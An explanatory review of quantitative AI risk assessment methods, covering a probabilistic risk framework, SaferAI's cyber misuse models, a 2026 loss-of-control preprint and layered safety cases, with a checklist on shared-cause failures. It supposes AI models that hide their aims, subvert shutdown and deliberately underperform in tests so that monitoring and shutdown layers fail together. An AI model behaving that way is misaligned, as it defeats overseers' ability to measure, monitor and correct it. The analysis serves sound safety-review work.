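*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a method and a spreadsheet workbook for assessing a whole AI system. Assessors work through four kinds of "aspect": what the system can do, its knowledge of risky fields, what it can reach (such as the internet), and which parts of society it could harm. For each aspect they write risk pathways, which are chains of events from a property of the system to a harm. They give each harm one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The likelihood levels range from odds between 1:1 and 1:10 down to odds longer than one in a trillion. A table converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9, and a report card shows the highest risk levels.

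Pathways in this framework have no separate place for barriers. Assessors describe the system's safeguards in its general documentation and include a safeguard's failure as a step in the pathway. For example, if testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would consider that figure when estimating the step "circumvention of safety guidelines". An assessor of the database agent could write the failures of the filter, the monitor and the reviewer as three steps or as one. A single step requires the assessor to estimate how often all three fail together, whereas with three steps they may just look up three separate miss rates.

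Wisakanto and colleagues' rule for combining steps is sound. In their example, an assessor multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps, so the steps don't need to be independent. They also tell assessors to consider dependencies between steps and suggest Bayesian networks for groups of related pathways, but otherwise leave assessors to judge how much a dependency changes the probabilities. A reviewer should therefore check the log in which assessors record their reasoning to see whether each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. For example, "the monitor misses 5%" is a warning sign because the formula needs the percentage it misses of the commands that got past the filter.

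Two further tools deal with interactions. One is a matrix for considering aspects in pairs, and the other is a list of "propagation operators", the mechanisms by which a risk spreads or grows. One operator is correlation, as when several hospitals adopt similar models and treat the same patients unfairly. Assessors use both tools to find new scenarios, but the tools do not correct the probabilities of scenarios already identified. Only the deeper versions of the assessment include these tools. Each report card carries a code for the version, so a reviewer can tell whether the assessors looked for interactions.

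A shared cause can move a result from one likelihood band to another, even though the bands are wide. If the company's barriers failed independently, the chance of at least one harmful event in a year would be about 1%. With a shared-cause probability γ of 0.002, it is about 19%, which falls in the top band. The gateway fault on its own raises the chance from 1% to 2.7%, and both values could easily fall in the same band.

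A bigger problem is that the report card doesn't show whether scenarios share a cause of failure. It combines scenarios by taking the highest risk level among them, so that a serious risk does not disappear in an average. Suppose that ten pathways each have a 1% chance of causing harm in a year. If they are unrelated, there is nearly a 10% chance of some harm, usually from one pathway. If all ten depend on one monitor and fail together, there is a 1% chance of ten harms at once. The report card would look the same in both cases. A reviewer can tell them apart only by searching the log for a monitor, model or supplier that appears in many pathways.

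The numbers come mostly from judgement. Members of a team make separate estimates, compare their reasons where they differ widely, and use the highest estimate that remains. This protects against one overoptimistic assessor but not against a cause that nobody on the team considered. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and hard to validate, and call for better methods of modelling correlated failures across several AI systems. When they published, the workbook was an early version in its first user tests, and they had yet to publish full case studies. The framework therefore shows how an assessor might work, but it has no track record.

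### SaferAI's cyber models

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, went further and estimated risk in numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. To take invented figures, if 100 attackers each made 10 attempts a year, 1% of attempts succeeded and each success caused $500,000 of damage, the expected damage would be $5 million a year.

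The researchers first estimate each factor for a world without useful AI. They then estimate how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks in either Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities.

The models leave out the AI developer's own barriers. They assume that attackers have complete access to the system's dangerous capabilities, either because the attackers got around the safeguards or because they used a model whose weights anyone can download. Like a consequence-based analysis, the calculation starts with the filters and monitors already defeated, so it cannot overstate how independent they are. But it also cannot show how much a safeguard reduces risk. A developer who multiplied the estimated damage by the miss rates of its filter and its monitor would reintroduce the error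 by treating the two as independent.

The victim's defences enter the calculation through the probability that an attack succeeds. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics, and require every step to succeed. In their companion paper on the method, they explain that the probability of each step assumes that the earlier ones have succeeded, so the probabilities can again be multiplied.

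The researchers also ask experts for one probability that covers every use of a tactic, which avoids treating repeated uses as independent. An intruder may have to move from one computer to another several times, and a method that worked once will probably work again. If the first move succeeds half the time and each of the next two then succeeds 95% of the time, all three succeed in about 45% of attacks. If the moves were independent and each succeeded half the time, all three would succeed in only 12.5%.

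When an attacker has alternative routes, dependence between them lowers the overall chance of success rather than raising it. Suppose there are two ways into a network and each works 30% of the time. If they are independent, at least one works 51% of the time. If the same defence stops both, so that they fail together, the figure is 30%. The method treats alternative routes as independent unless they share a step, which it calculates only once. Overlooking a shared cause would therefore make the estimate for these routes too high. A reviewer has to check whether the attacker needs every step or only one of them before deciding whether an error makes the estimate too high or too low.

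The method represents shared causes with a Bayesian network, in which a factor such as the attacker's skill can influence several steps. If the dependence has no identifiable cause, analysts can use a copula, a function that links several probabilities without changing any of them individually. The researchers left copulas out of the cyber models for simplicity. They also did not model the link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

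Murray and colleagues took more care with disagreement between experts, drawing all the numbers for a given simulation run from the same expert. Suppose an attack has five steps, and one expert gives each step an 80% chance of success while another gives each 40%. The attack would succeed 33% of the time by the first expert's estimates and 1% by the second's, for an average of 17%. A simulation that picked an expert afresh for each step would average only 8%, because it would mix the two views within one attack.

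The evidence behind the factors is uneven. One expert reviewed each model of the world without AI. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, and the researchers simulated experts with language models to produce estimates on a larger scale. The simulated experts agreed closely with the human ones on probabilities. They often predicted a smaller effect from AI on quantities, such as the number of attackers, and they were less uncertain. Their narrow ranges are weak evidence of agreement, since one language model played all the roles.

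The researchers also tested whether review catches mistakes. They altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that review would catch missing causes.

The AI systems available at the time increased the estimated damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

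All nine models depend on the benchmark scores. If testers fail to bring out everything a system can do, or if the system deliberately does badly, the scores are too low and every model understates the risk. Murray and colleagues call this a "massive common cause" and expect it would outweigh every other parameter if they added it to the network.

Suppose each of the nine models predicts $10 million of damage a year, and there is a 20% chance that the true figure is five times higher because the tests understated the AI system's ability. The expected total is $162 million a year whether or not the errors are linked. The chance that all nine models are wrong at once, which would bring the total to $450 million, is about one in two million if the errors are independent and 20% if the same testing error affects all nine.

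### A preprint that estimates loss of control

A June 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed estimates a 12.8% chance that people will lose control of advanced AI by 2070. Its bow-tie diagram has loss of control in the middle and six threats on the left, such as a model that hides its aims. Each threat has two or three preventive barriers. The calculation multiplies each threat's probability by the failure rates of its barriers, then adds the six results. Each input has a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from those ranges. In 90% of the runs, the result was between 11.3% and 14.4%.

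The assessment explicitly treats the barriers as independent and warns that this may understate correlated failures. Its inputs are all published, so a reader can check how much the independence assumption matters. The table starts from the most likely value of each input and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption about the barriers | Loss of control by 2070 |
|---|---|
| All barriers fail independently | 12.4% |
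| Training has already failed if a model is hiding its aims | 19.7% |
| For each threat, one cause defeats all its barriers in 10% of cases | 20.1% |
| For each threat, the barriers fail together as often as their failure rates allow | 37.7% |

Even the modest changes in the middle rows move the result well outside the published interval. The last row is the best-barrier limit, applied to each threat separately.

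The second row concerns what each probability is conditional on. The preprint gives the hidden-aims threat a 20% probability and lists three barriers: training the model to accept correction, techniques for aligning it with human aims, and monitoring. Their failure rates are 60%, 45% and 50%, so the probability that the threat gets past all three is 2.7%. But if a model hides its aims after training, the training has already failed, so the first two barriers should not reduce the probability again. With monitoring as the only barrier, the result is 10%. The same question arises for another of the six threats, that an AI system subverts its shutdown mechanisms, because one of the barriers against it is a set of redundant kill switches.

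Dependence between the threats has the opposite effect and would make the total too high. Adding the six results assumes that only one threat could occur, but a single model might hide its aims, gather resources and resist shutdown. This error does not predictably cancel the error about the barriers.

The interval is narrow because the simulation samples its input estimates independently, an assumption separate from the independence of the barriers. In any one run, some of the 23 inputs on the left of the diagram come out high and others low, and the differences largely cancel. In reality, someone who has underestimated one threat has probably underestimated others for the same reason. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the result is 8.2% with all six threat probabilities at their lowest values and 17.9% with all at their highest, both far outside the 90% interval. If all 23 inputs rose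 and fell together, the same ranges would give a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The interval's narrowness mostly results from the sampling method, although the paper interprets it as a sign of robustness.

The same barrier can also appear under several threats. Alignment techniques and controls on computing power each protect against three. The authors describe drawing every input independently, so alignment techniques could be strong against one threat and weak against another in the same run.

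The ranges don't reflect the strength of the evidence, because all 30 barriers, on both sides of the diagram, have a range of exactly ten percentage points either way. Many of the notes on sources say that the figure is inferred and has no direct quotation behind it. The failure rate for containing an AI system rests partly on accounts of role-play, in which one person pretends to be an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The assessment also cites its agreement with expert surveys as support, but some of its inputs were derived from those surveys.

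On the right of the diagram, the authors report an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale if control is lost, and conclude that mitigation works in most scenarios. The score does not support that conclusion, because their formula multiplies each outcome by the 12.8% chance of losing control and so averages in the cases where control is kept. Without that factor, the same inputs give about 14, which is off the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that could occur together.

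### Safety cases built from several layers

A reviewer can ask the same questions of a developer's safety case, which combines claims even if it gives no overall probability. Murray and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to build safety cases into their research and governance. They also report that simple methods of quantifying safety cases often assume that the arguments being combined are independent, which is a known weakness.

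The effect of assuming independence depends on the structure of the case. If the conclusion needs ten claims to all be true and the reviewer is 95% confident in each, assuming independence gives about 60% confidence in the conclusion. If the claims are instead either all true or all false, the confidence is 95%, so independence is the more cautious assumption in this case.

In a layered safety case, any one layer is supposed to be enough to prevent harm. A developer might argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, that monitoring would catch the model if it tried, and that staff could shut it down in time. If each argument has a 10% chance of being wrong and they are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But a model that deliberately does badly in tests would make the first argument false. The developer may also have measured the monitor on the model's behaviour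 in tests, and planned the shutdown around the abilities it showed there. If there is a 5% chance that the model is doing badly on purpose, and this defeats all three arguments, the chance that all three are wrong is about 5%, fifty times higher.

A reviewer should check whether the developer gives a reason for treating the safety layers as failing independently. Valid reasons include a joint test of the whole system, or a design feature that only one layer has, such as a fixed limit in a database. Citing "defence in depth" or the number of layers is not a reason. If the developer gives none, the reviewer should give the case no more credit than its best single layer deserves.

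Wisakanto and colleagues add that developers have an incentive to define the setting narrowly so that they can complete the argument, which then misses risks outside that setting. In a layered case, the reviewer can check whether all the layers cover the same setting. For example, monitoring that applies only to the developer's own service offers no protection when a customer runs the model elsewhere.

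### Gaps in the research and in the EU code

Jackson and colleagues noted that many AI risk models simply assume independence, and the June preprint is one of them. The cyber models only partly assume it.

The three assessments also show how hard it is to compare models with different structures. The first produces a risk level from 0 to 9, the second a sum of money per year, and the third a probability by 2070, so a regulator could not rank the risks or add them up.

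SaferAI's risk models partly address Ziosi and colleagues' objection to capability thresholds, since they turn a benchmark score into an estimate of damage. But they leave out the barriers that a developer puts around its AI model, the part of the calculation where a common-cause failure would matter most to the developer.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to four kinds of systemic risk: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Murray and colleagues designed their method for all four but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Wisakanto and colleagues matched their framework to the third draft of the code, including its provisions on analysing systemic risks and deciding which are acceptable.

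The code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define it, so it is unclear whether a developer that multiplies the miss rates of its safeguards would comply. The IAEA no longer considers it adequate to leave out common-cause failures, and an AI regulator could reasonably ask a developer either to model shared causes or to explain why there are none.

### A checklist for reviewers

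The checks below need only the published document and a calculator. The shared-cause check starts with a tenth of the best barrier's miss rate, a value borrowed from the screening rule for nuclear equipment. AI barriers that share a model or a policy may need a much higher value.

| Check | What to do |
|---|---|
| Harm and unit | Find the exact harm, the period, and what counts as one demand. Make sure that the number of demands and the miss rates use the same unit. |
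| Barriers | List every barrier that the result relies on, and any that the authors assume attackers have already defeated. |
| Multiplication | Mark each place where miss rates multiply. Ask whether the testers measured each later rate on cases that the earlier barriers had missed. |
| Threats that include a failure | Ask whether the starting event already means that a barrier has failed. If so, set that barrier's miss rate to 100%. |
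| Best-barrier limit | Compare the joint miss rate with that of the best single barrier. A higher figure is an arithmetic error. |
| Shared cause | Add a shared-cause probability of a tenth of the best barrier's miss rate, and see whether the conclusion survives. |
| Repeated items | Search for a model, benchmark, supplier or policy that appears in several branches. Vary it everywhere at once. |
| Interval | Set all the inputs to their pessimistic values together. If the result falls far outside the interval, ask why the errors should cancel. |
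| Sources | Separate tests, incidents and judgement. Do not count agreement with a source that also supplied the inputs. |
| Size of joint tests | If the authors report no joint misses in *n* independent cases, treat 3/*n* as the upper limit. |
| Behaviour in tests | Ask which numbers would be wrong if the model behaved better, or performed worse, in tests than in use. |
| Expiry | Look for the versions tested and the changes that would make the assessment out of date. |
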